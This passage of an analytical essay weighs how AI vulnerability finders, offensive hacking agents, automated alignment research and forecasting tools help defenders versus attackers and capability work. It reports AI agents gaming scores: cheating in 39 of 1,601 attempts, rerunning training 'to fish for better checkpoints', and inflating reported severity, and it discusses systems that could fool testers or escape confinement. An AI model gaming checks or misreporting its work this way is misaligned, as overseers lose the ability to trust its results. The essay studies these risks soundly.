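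VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) treats the 217 as a staggering failure. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked this reading against Anthropic's dashboard and found it too harsh. Of the 5,087 flaws reported to 680 projects, the dashboard lists 629 for which maintainers have released a repair, whether or not they answered the report. VulnCheck also sells vulnerability data and ends its article by advertising its products. Cornelißen thinks this explains the article's tone but does not make its numbers wrong.

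Even by the fairer measure, maintainers had repaired only about 12% of the flaws reported to them by November, compared with 14% of the serious ones in May. Many of the reports were only weeks old, so the share should rise. The 94.2% figure measures validity, not repair. It covers about a sixth of the suspected flaws and counts a flaw as valid even if someone else had already reported it or the maintainers see no reason to fix it.

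Report quality has suffered as well as speed. In October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that scans the code of participating projects and sends them the model's reports before anyone has reviewed them. By November, according to VulnCheck, curl's maintainers had assessed 25 of 34 published reports, rejecting 19 and rating the other six as minor. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Reviewing many inflated reports leaves maintainers less time for the accurate ones.

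On 26 October, curl's maintainers responded to the large number of reports from all sources by requiring that low- and medium-severity flaws be reported publicly. This saves them work, and each flaw alone may do little damage. But Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks had found that a strong model can combine minor flaws into a serious attack, so public lists of minor flaws may be more useful to attackers than before.

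### Shorter deadlines for private reports

Private disclosure gives maintainers time to fix a flaw, on the assumption that nobody else will find it in the meantime. AI has weakened that assumption. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that separate searches are finding the same flaw more often as models improve. From 1 January 2027, the company will therefore give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 for high and critical flaws, and 45 days for others. After a patch appears, it will wait 30 days instead of 45 before publishing full details. The seven-day deadline for flaws that attackers are already using will stay the same.

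Suppose there is a hypothetical 5% chance each month that someone else finds a given flaw. The chance that the flaw is still private after three months is 0.95³, or about 86%. If the monthly chance of discovery rises to 30%, the chance that the flaw is still private is 70% after one month and 0.7³, or about 34%, after three.

The benefit of a shorter disclosure deadline depends on maintainers working faster to meet it. Suppose a repair takes two months regardless of the deadline. Under the 90-day rule, a flaw with a 30% monthly chance of rediscovery would have a 49% chance (0.7²) of staying private until it is patched. Under a strict 30-day rule, the flaw would become public a month before the patch. Some users could protect themselves in other ways during that month, but attackers would no longer need to search for the flaw.

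Anthropic has softened the rule in several ways. It will agree to longer schedules for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and it sends a patch or workaround with its reports where it can. Serious flaws already past the old deadline get 30 more days before publication. Reports that no person has reviewed are exempt from the new rule. The rule still puts the most pressure on the volunteers who have the least capacity, and how they respond will determine whether it shortens the time attackers have to exploit flaws or only alerts attackers to them.

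### What happens to flaws after publication

VulnCheck's study of the first half of 2026 found that 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI help had been exploited. It is the best available check on whether published discoveries lead to attacks. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck compiled the list from a personal record of flaws credited to Anthropic and from data collected by the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. He then searched VulnCheck's catalogue for confirmed attacks.

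The result was 1.3%, compared with 1.4% for all vulnerabilities in VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report*. But the 1.3% is based on only fourteen cases, so it is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.8% to 2.2%.

The comparison may also understate how often attackers exploit AI-found flaws. The 1.4% is the 495 flaws first known to be attacked in those six months, apparently including older ones, divided by the number of flaws published in the same period. Flaws found with AI had little time to attract attackers, because the largest discovery programmes started late. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) reports that Glasswing began in April, and that Microsoft's MDASH and OpenAI's Daybreak followed in May. The median time from publication to known exploitation was 80 days, so the figure of 14 will probably grow. Only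 a large increase would change the overall picture, however, and a later count is reassuring. By 9 November, VulnCheck had found attacks on two of the 442 published vulnerabilities it had tracked that were credited to Anthropic.

Neither count covers flaws that attackers keep secret, but these may be detectable indirectly, because they should raise the share of exploited flaws that attackers were using on or before the day of publication. That share fell from 28.9% in 2025 to 23.4% in the first half of 2026. The drop is evidence against a wave of secret discoveries in that period, but only mild evidence, because the figures cover only attacks that somebody noticed.

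Google's figures extend two months later and look worse. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of discovery and exploitation. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that attackers had exploited 141 flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. VulnCheck's much larger total comes from a different catalogue. Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, reports that zero-day attacks rose less, from an average of eight a month to 11, with a jump to 22 in August.

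Most of the growth therefore came from flaws that already had patches. Google's analysts think attackers may now be using AI to study patches and published details, because this takes less effort than finding new flaws. If so, attackers can learn something from every published repair about the systems that have not installed it, and faster discovery gives them more repairs to study. But the number of flaws available to attack also doubled between January and August, so attacks might have increased even if attackers had learned nothing new.

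Flaws that Google judged likely to be AI discoveries were also more dangerous on one measure. Half of them let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of other flaws. Mascellino reports Google's explanation that researchers tend to point their agents at critical systems, so the difference reflects the choice of targets as well as the models. On Google's risk scale, likely AI discoveries were more often medium risk (58% against 28%) and less often low risk (39% against 69%). About 3% of each group rated above medium.

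In one case, attackers exploited a flaw that a defender's AI had discovered. An autonomous research agent from Hacktron AI found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. Within four days of disclosure, Google saw one group of attackers exploiting it, and within seven days, five more. The attackers stole data and installed further malicious software. Critics of automated discovery worry that disclosure will lead to attacks in this way. Still, a human researcher's report would have exposed the same unpatched systems, and without the agent, an attacker might have found the flaw first. Google calls confirmed attacks on AI-found flaws an early indicator and not yet a trend.

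### What attackers do with AI themselves

Attackers who run their own searches are harder to count. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the first zero-day exploit that its analysts believe criminals developed with AI. The exploit let someone with a valid password bypass two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool. The criminals planned to use it on a large scale, but Google alerted the software's maker and may have prevented the attack. The criminals' mistakes probably also hindered them, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and the flaw now has a patch.

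Google Threat Intelligence Group has high confidence that a model helped both to find the flaw and to build the exploit, though it does not think the model was Google's own Gemini. It based this on the exploit's structure and content, which included textbook formatting, many explanatory notes and an invented severity score. These are good signs that a model wrote the exploit, but less direct evidence of how the flaw was found. The group adds that the flaw was a logic error, a type that language models spot well and conventional scanners often miss.

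The case shows that the danger is real, but not how common it is. A more careful group could have removed the signs of AI use, so the first AI-built exploit that analysts recognised may not be the first that anyone made. Past attacks also take time to discover. In its review of zero-day attacks in 2025, Google Cloud warned that its numbers might change as old incidents come to light and that it may not know of all exploitation. The criminals may also have used an ordinary coding model. If so, AI in general helped them, and choosing not to build defensive tools would not have prevented the attack.

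The link to spillover is clearer for tools that security professionals published for defence. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw a group with suspected ties to China use two AI agents made for security testing against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. Such agents look for weaknesses in a system, which helps both a company testing its own defences and an intruder acting without permission. According to Google, the two agents together automated much of the work of exploring targets and checking for flaws, with little human oversight.

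Other attackers experimented with a public add-on for an AI coding tool, built from more than 85,000 vulnerability reports that a Chinese platform had collected between 2010 and 2016. People had submitted the reports so that companies could fix the flaws, but the collection could also help a model look for flaws as an experienced researcher would.

Intruders borrowed security testers' tools long before AI, but AI agents also supply labour. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a North Korean group that sent a model thousands of repetitive requests to analyse known flaws and check exploits, and judges that the resulting collection of exploits would have been impractical to manage without AI. For a state-backed group that already employs experts, the gain is therefore mostly in scale. Google's account does not establish how much the borrowed agents achieved beyond what the group could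 have done by hand, and an estimate of the spillover would need that figure.

The maker of an open tool, like the maker of an open-weight model, cannot take it back from a particular hostile group. But the same openness benefits small companies that cannot pay professional testers.

### Whether defenders should build attackers

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, accept that AI will help attackers and conclude that defenders should develop offensive agents first. Their argument starts from money. Skilled labour is scarce, so attackers have had to choose between tailored attacks on a few rich targets and crude attacks on many. An attack pays when

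(chance of success) × (value of the target) > (cost of the attempt).

Suppose an expert's tailored attack costs $10,000 and works half the time. It pays only against targets worth more than $20,000. An agent that costs $5 per attempt and succeeds once in a hundred tries pays against any target worth more than $500. An attacker can therefore profit from an agent that usually fails, and thousands of small organisations that were never worth an expert's time become worth attacking.

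Zhuo and colleagues then argue that safeguards inside AI models will not stop this, because attackers can run open-weight models on their own machines and train the safeguards away. Since they consider such attacks inevitable, they want defenders to know in advance how attacks will unfold, and they propose three steps:

- build benchmarks that cover every stage of an attack;
- train agents to find flaws in real software, instead of relying on fixed workflows;
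- confine offensive agents to audited test environments, and transfer what they learn to agents that can only defend.

Events since February have strengthened the premise about agents' ability. The paper reported 28.9% as the best CyberGym score and suggested agents might not routinely discover new zero-days. Within months, scores had passed 85% and Mythos Preview was finding previously unknown flaws in bulk. The proposal also addresses a real need, because maintainers with too many reports would benefit from knowing which flaws an attacker would use.

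One serious objection is that benchmarks for every stage of an attack would help any developer, including a hostile one, improve an attacking agent, because, as Forethought observes, good metrics speed up whatever they measure. Publishing the benchmarks would weaken the confinement in the third step, but keeping them secret would limit how many defenders could use them.

A confined agent might also not stay confined. Zhuo and colleagues argue against relying on access controls partly because restricted models can leak and others can replicate them, yet their plan relies on access controls for the most dangerous agents. The transfer to "defensive-only" agents is also uncertain, because an agent that has learned to recognise which flaws are exploitable has learned much of what an attacker wants to know, even if it refuses to write the exploit.

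The inevitability of attacks is a weaker reason to train better attacking agents than it sounds, because a project that does so may bring those attacks forward. Whether that is worth it depends on how much the same project speeds up repair. Judging by Glasswing's numbers, repair seems to be limited far more by the time of maintainers and reviewers than by a shortage of known flaws. Offensive agents would therefore help if they reduced the number of reports people have to read, but would slow repair further if they mainly produced more reports.

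The proposal is also poorly suited to protecting the victims in its own argument. Cheap attacks threaten old devices and small websites that hardly anyone maintains. A defender's agent can predict an attack on such a system and even write the patch, but someone still has to install it.

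## Whether research automation can speed up safety work alone

Research automation spills over mainly through research skill that also helps people build stronger AI, rather than through specific findings, as a vulnerability finder does. In interviews that Lermen (2026) cites, 20 of 25 leading AI researchers named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks. To get only the safety benefit, a developer has to automate parts of research that don't also help *capability work* (research that makes AI more powerful), or control what the automation of shared parts is used for.

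### Superalignment and human feedback

In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The team planned to build a roughly human-level automated researcher for *alignment*, the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. It would then run that researcher at enormous scale to work out how to control AI far smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then.

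The obvious objection to the plan was that an automated alignment researcher is also an automated AI researcher. The best answer was the promised computing power, which would at least have reserved some automated research for safety. But *Fortune* reported in May 2024 that the team never received the promised 20%. By then both leaders had left and OpenAI had dissolved the team.

OpenAI now uses the overlap between safety and capabilities research as an argument for automating AI research. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) repeats the company's goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and adds that it "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". That is probably true, but it means only that safety work would speed up along with other AI research, while differential acceleration requires safety work to speed up more.

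An older dispute is about the findings of safety research, which can spill over even if people do all the research themselves. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the first model is trained to give answers that the second scores highly. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017, for goals that nobody can write down as a formula. The method later helped turn language models that only continued a text into assistants that follow instructions, and OpenAI used it to make ChatGPT.

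Christiano defended RLHF research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, published in January 2023. He argued that RLHF was a sensible first step for harder alignment research to build on, that simpler methods such as imitating good answers worked nearly as well commercially, and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway. He also argued that holding it back might have led people to underestimate their models for longer and then face a more abrupt jump in capabilities. Critics, including Oliver Habryka of the forum LessWrong, put more weight on ChatGPT's effect on investment and competition.

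Nobody can rerun those years without the method, so the size of its effect is still a matter of opinion. Christiano's point that others would have adopted it also reduces the credit safety researchers can claim. But the case shows that a safety method can spill over because it works, since customers will pay for a model that does what they ask.

### A safety project that agents carried out

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tests how much of this work agents can now do. It covers ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief) and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours trying to reduce it in a small open-weight model.

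An agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up as a short paper. Once a monitoring model had approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about half an hour on one GPU and received a score. It then posted the result to a forum that all five agents could read, and started again.

Each failure had three to five benchmarks, scored from 0 to 1. The result on a benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

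(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model whose score rose from 0.4 to 0.7 would have closed half of its gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark, which falls to zero if any one benchmark fails to improve. Their best methods closed 96% of the gap for reward hacking, 82% for deception and 26% for sycophancy. The gains carried over to a benchmark that the agents never saw, and to models up to 4.7 times larger.

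Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers could not revise an idea after seeing its score, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore read the result as evidence for a division of labour in which people build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find.

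In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 examples, it closed 65% of the safety gap. The version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training closed 72%.

### The same steps in capability work

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides AI research into six categories (deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating) and more than sixty tasks, and rates how far current AI automates each. OpenAI sorts its own agents' work into the same six categories. All six apply to projects on deception as well as projects on raw ability, so any advantage for safety has to come from differences within the categories. The Anthropic study shows where those differences might be.

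| Step | What the agents did for safety | Use of the same skill in capability work |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Read papers and proposed training methods | High, since many of the methods are general |
| Code | Wrote the training programs | Almost the same |
| Experiment | Tried 44 to 221 methods per failure | Almost the same |
| Analysis | Compared scores and built on the best results | High wherever a score exists |
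| Judgement | Very little, because people chose the failures and benchmarks | Unclear |

AI tools that write code and run experiments for safety research transfer almost completely to capabilities research. A broken training run needs the same repair whether the researcher wants a more honest model or a stronger one. Agents have also improved quickly at these steps. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives figures from OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, published in November. In October, OpenAI's agents completed, without human help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved watching training runs for problems, but at only 25% of jobs that involved writing the code that runs finished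 models. Some of the rise since March may have come from researchers learning to delegate more suitable tasks.

Ideas transfer less completely. When agents in the Anthropic study worked on power seeking, 95% of their methods used preference optimisation, a family of techniques that also improves ordinary chatbots. But when they worked on sycophancy, 98% of their methods followed an approach from a paper on that subject. Agents that started from a human researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own. Agents may also be starting to contribute ideas to capability research. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), staff in OpenAI's interviews credited people with the sampled ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra, but said that the company's coding agent had helped with key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

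Epoch AI ran the closest capability counterpart to the Anthropic study. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how two models, each with 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, tried to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that neither had seen. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after Epoch AI adjusted for the slower training.

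| | Chen and colleagues | Owen and Bye |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Reduce a known failure | Invent a technique that raises ability |
| Starting point | A small model with no treatment for the failure | A strong existing method |
| Human comparison | Ideas from up to eight hours' work, with no revision | A finished research paper |
| Best result | 26–96% of the gap closed | 15% of the human gain |

The two studies suggest that the difficulty of a problem matters more than the field it belongs to. They don't show that agents are better at safety research, because the safety agents had an easier starting point and a weaker human comparison, and the studies mostly used different models.

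Bad habits transfer too. Both of Epoch AI's models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and 26 of those 39 used the same trick.

### Whether agents can judge safety research

Judgement is the step where safety work might differ most from capability work, and agents are still poor at it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether models could tell which of two safety research proposals an experienced researcher preferred. Ten researchers rated 135 proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was confident and saw a clear difference. Other researchers agreed with those preferences about 77% of the time. The best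 model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and no other model did better than chance.

Even the 60% score could be due to luck. With 92 pairs, pure guessing has a standard error of √(0.25/92), or about 5 percentage points. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and the luckiest of 19 guessers would be expected to score close to 60%. But Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, and it improved similarly in a second version of the test, which is harder to explain by luck alone. None of the other models tested this way improved in both versions.

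The human ratings in the test are weak as well. Before discussion, and with no filter for confidence, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time. A reader who commented on *TASTE* calculated that raters had about ten minutes per proposal, and thought neither people nor models could form a considered opinion that quickly. The scores therefore reflect quick agreement among experts, which may be a poor predictor of which projects would have succeeded.

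If agents do learn to judge safety proposals, they may also be able to apply that skill to other AI research. *TastyBench* argues that research taste multiplies the value of computing power, because a researcher who picks the right experiment learns more from the same hardware. The models it tested were quite bad at predicting which papers would quickly gain citations, but they were older models, and the paper notes that citations may be a flawed measure. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SoundnessBench*, built a larger test from 1,099 machine-learning proposals, so developers can already measure general judgement about AI research without help from safety researchers.

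### Assets that mainly help safety

Some products of a safety project are much less useful to capability researchers. A test for deception measures whether a model will state something it knows to be false, and training against such a test need not make the model more capable. The Anthropic agents depended on tests of this kind. When they trained against only one benchmark, the results did not generalise, so each failure needed several tests that measured it in different ways, all of which people had to choose and check.

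But a safety benchmark can measure general ability under another name. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues examined this by combining many language models' scores on ordinary ability tests into one capability score per model. They then correlated it with the models' scores on safety benchmarks. Some supposed safety scores, including those on a popular test of truthfulness, rose closely with general ability. A developer could therefore report progress on safety after merely training a stronger model. Other benchmarks showed little or no such link, and Ren and colleagues wanted safety research to concentrate on those. (A correlation across models does not establish that working on a benchmark speeds up capability. It only shows that the benchmark cannot tell the two kinds of progress apart.)

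Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly lowered a model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or instruction-following. They wanted fixes that did no damage, so they did not penalize methods that raised those scores. A project worried about spillover would also need to check for increases.

Spillover also depends on which failures the research targets. Customers dislike chatbots that invent facts or obey instructions hidden in a web page, so an inexpensive fix for either problem makes a product easier to sell. Training on human feedback spilled over into commercial products this way. Tests for covert power seeking or for deception under pressure have less commercial appeal, at least while models mostly do routine work.

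Records of past safety research are harder to classify. Forethought suggests collecting researchers' working notes and conversations to train future systems for a given field. An agent trained on a good safety researcher's notes would learn what safety researchers worry about, but also how to debug a training run and when to abandon a bad idea. Baig and colleagues share their data only with safety researchers who request it. This limits who can train on the data but doesn't change what a model would learn from it.

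The software around the agents is the asset least specific to safety work. In the Anthropic study, it included the shared forum, the literature survey, the leaderboard and the monitor. Removing the forum reduced the improvement on sycophancy by about 6 percentage points, and removing the survey reduced it by nearly 9, though each figure comes from a single run. Neither tool is specific to sycophancy. Chen and colleagues have published their code, and anyone could replace its safety benchmarks with tests of ability.

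### Whether easy scoring favours capability work

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* notes that agents make progress on tasks where success is easy to verify, but that AI research can be much messier. Its two case studies offer early evidence that agents cannot yet do open-ended research. So if capability progress is easier to verify than safety progress, automation will favour capability, even in a company that gives its safety and capability researchers the same agents.

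Capability research is probably easier to grade than safety research. A capability researcher can often check whether a new model solves more problems than the old one. A safety researcher may want to know how a future system would behave once it can fool its testers, and nobody can run that test today. Chen and colleagues share this concern despite their own results. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour, but harder failures may appear only when an AI system works for days. The team therefore expects that alignment could improve more slowly than capability.

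Mistakes are also more dangerous when they are hard to see. A false claim about capability tends to be exposed when a bigger model built on it performs worse than expected. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis and colleagues, 2026) warns that automated safety research could lead people to believe that a dangerous system is safe, even if no agent sabotages the work. The paper expects agents' errors to be correlated because the agents share training data and methods. Suppose that three pieces of evidence for a system's safety each have a 10% chance of being wrong. All three would be wrong in one case in a thousand (0.1³) if the errors were independent, but in one case in ten if they always came from the same faulty assumption.

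People can't easily check the work either. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects at the organisation Arcadia Impact. In each, AI agents produced a couple of hundred batches of code changes full of jargon, and researchers who read them often formed wrong impressions. The agents also tended to raise the score without really addressing the safety question behind it.

One reply is that plenty of safety problems do have scores. The ten failures are examples, and *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, studied another, which is how to train a strong model when the only supervisor is a weaker one. A score of 1.0 meant that the strong model did as well as it would have if it had learned from correct answers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that nine agents reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000.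 The problem matters for safety because people may one day have to supervise AI that knows more than they do. But a method that gets strong performance out of poor supervision would interest any AI company, so work on a safety problem can spill over even when the problem is easy to score.

Another reply is that capability research also has parts that can't be scored. The Rundown AI reports that staff whom OpenAI interviewed complained about their agents' research judgement. Epoch AI's agents failed at a whole project even though its final result had a score. A reader's comment on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* adds that ordinary science needs conceptual thinking, so companies will pay to make AI good at it. Safety researchers would then benefit from that skill, but companies would already have used it for capability research. This reply is therefore more reassuring about whether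 automated safety research will ever work than about whether it will arrive in time.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has made the fullest case for going ahead. *AI for AI safety* (2025) describes two feedback loops. In one, AI labour makes AI more capable; in the other, it improves safety research, risk assessment and people's ability to hold back. The aim is to keep the second loop strong enough to control the first. Carlsmith hopes for a period when AI can help a great deal but cannot yet overpower the people using it. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* adds that making superintelligence safe may take a huge amount of difficult work in a short time, and that human researchers are slow and scarce. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* says that without automation, people would probably have to severely restrain advances in frontier AI capabilities.

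Carlsmith would address the scoring problem by starting with experiments. Agents that are good at experimental work could test and improve how people evaluate AI, including methods for detecting a system that schemes against its developers. Better evaluation would then make it easier to check work that is harder to score. This seems the most promising reply because it uses an ability agents already have to develop the evaluation methods that safety research lacks. However, it depends on the early evaluations being good enough to build on, which Bowkis and colleagues doubt.

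### Reserving computing power for safety

Even if a tool can speed up both safety and capabilities research, a company can choose which to use it for. Forethought expects these choices to matter more as automation proceeds, because the speed of research will depend increasingly on who gets the computing power.

Suppose a company spends 10% of its research effort on safety and 90% on capability, and AI agents then make safety work twice as productive and capability work three times as productive. To keep the old balance between the two, the company would have to raise safety's share to a seventh, or about 14%. That is feasible, but both kinds of research would then run at almost three times their former speed, and courts, legislatures and the public would not speed up to match. Reserving computing power for safety can preserve its position relative to capability, but it can't restore the time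 these institutions would have had to respond.

Computing power reserved for safety work also has to be protected from other uses. In August 2026, OpenAI tightened security on its Astra model after early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the computing power going to Astra-class models in one type of training fell by 59.2%, but other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. OpenAI concluded that computing power under new controls naturally moves to other research. A rule that only forbids certain work will therefore tend to shift computing power to other work, which may not be safety work.

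Still, there is some sign of a shift toward safety work at OpenAI. Between January and September, contributions to safety and alignment, which the company measures in workweeks, rose by 77%, the largest absolute increase of any research area it tracks, according to EconoTimes. OpenAI attributes this partly to new staff and partly to the aftermath of a security incident in July. The count measures effort, so it doesn't show how much safety improved.

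### Measuring the spillover directly

None of these studies measured how much an improvement made for safety research also helps capability research. A direct experiment would start with one agent and make a second version of it, improved only for safety work, for example by training it on records of past safety research. Both versions would then attempt safety and capability projects that neither had seen, with equal budgets. Judges who didn't know which version had done the work would estimate how many hours of human labour each had saved. The spillover ratio is

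(extra hours saved per 100 hours of capability work) / (extra hours saved per 100 hours of safety work).

A third version, given the same amount of extra training on unrelated material, would show how much of the gain had nothing to do with safety. Repeating the experiment for each asset would show whether test suites, research notes or agent software spill over most.

The ratio strongly affects whether the improved agent is worth building. Suppose a safety method is 30 months away and the dangerous capability it answers is 24 months away, so the defensive lead is −6 months. The agent cuts the time to the safety method by 10%, so the method arrives in month 27. If the ratio is 0.2, the agent cuts the time to the capability by 2%. The capability then arrives about half a month early, and the undefended period shrinks by 2.5 months. If the ratio is 1, the capability arrives in month 21.6, so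 the undefended period shrinks by only 0.6 months and everyone has 2.4 months less to prepare. By the test used earlier, the agent would then be worth building only if an undefended month were at least four times as bad as a lost month of preparation. With the lower ratio, a fifth as bad would be enough.

Such an experiment would be expensive, and secrecy would get in the way. The research group METR has already tried to measure one side of the comparison, though not in a controlled experiment. It found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic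 said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Because publishing detailed evidence about the spillover can itself cause more spillover, an outside group would probably have to run the experiment inside a company and publish little more than the ratio.

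## How forecasting systems and AI advisers can serve harmful aims

Forecasting systems produce probabilities, and AI advisers produce plans. Unlike a working exploit, which can do damage directly, these outputs cause harm only through what people do with them. Accurate forecasts and good advice can help a general plan an invasion as much as they can help a diplomat prevent one.

### How a forecasting system works

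Most of these systems are ordinary language models with extra software that leads them through a research process. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) used a system from FutureSearch to estimate how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. Within two minutes the system had started three subagents to research parts of the question and had read 16 websites. After five minutes it gave a probability of 7% and cited 212 sources, at a cost of $8. A rival company's system gave 8.8%, and a human *superforecaster*, someone with an unusually good record of prediction, estimated 5–10%.

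According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, Cassi AI's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and filters out old or irrelevant results. Several models then make forecasts, and another model evaluates their reasoning and produces the final forecast.

Once people know what happened, they can score the forecast. The usual measure is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose a system gives 80% to a ceasefire that happens and 30% to an election that does not. Its average score is

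[(0.8 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)²] / 2 = (0.04 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.065.

Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Because errors are squared, confident mistakes raise the score sharply. A forecast of 95% for an event that does not happen scores about 0.90.

Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* explains that ForecastBench, the institute's public test of AI forecasters, converts this into a Brier Index, on which coin-flip guessing scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) explains that a forecaster would score 68.9 by giving 68.9% to every event that happened and 31.1% to every event that did not. This corresponds to 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so the two forecasts above would score about 74.5.

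### AI forecasters against human experts

Harford reports that the typical superforecaster scores 68.9 on this index, the best specialised AI systems 68.8, ordinary people 62.8, and language models with no special tuning just over 61. The Forecasting Research Institute had announced in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

The human scores date from 2024, however, and the AI systems answered later questions. The institute adjusts for how hard the questions were but admits the adjustment grows less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although teams do better, and hardly updated their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the dispute, but both points are fair.

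The forecasting site Metaculus avoids the problem by giving the same questions to its professional forecasters and to AI bots in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports how a team of the ten best bots scored against the professionals. A negative score means that the professionals won.

| Season | Bot team's average score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
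| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest gap between professional forecasters and bots is far too small to distinguish from luck, although four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. AI is therefore now roughly as good as expert forecasters on the kind of question used in tournaments. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general chatbots are only about six months behind the specialised systems.

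AI forecasting tools mostly save time and money for a hostile government that can already hire analysts, since a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. Someone plotting a crime gains more, because they could not realistically have told such a team what they were planning.

But tournament results may overstate how well a system would answer a plotter's questions. Many of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets, and entrants are given the current market price, which wouldn't exist for a secret plan. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that by 11 August none of the 527 entrants had reliably beaten that price, and neither had the superforecasters. Good Judgment notes that one older model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

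### Predicting which AI experiments will succeed

Forecasting has its best-documented capability spillover in AI research itself, where predicting which experiments will fail saves computing power.

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this skill built from conference papers. Given a research goal and two competing ideas, a model had to predict which idea had done better on most of the benchmarks. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs, gave it a tool that searched earlier literature, and tested it on 1,585 newer pairs. It chose correctly 77% of the time.

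General-purpose models got only about half of the pairs right, even with the same search tool. But an answer counted as wrong if it changed when the two ideas swapped places, so a model that guessed separately for each order would score about 25%.

The system also beat human experts, but on a small sample. Twenty-five researchers in language processing worked in groups of five on 45 pairs from their own specialities. Their majority verdicts were right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the system was right on 29 (64.4%). If the best researcher on each topic had answered alone, the humans would have got 27 right. On unpublished projects, which no model could have seen in training, the system was right 63.6% of the time.

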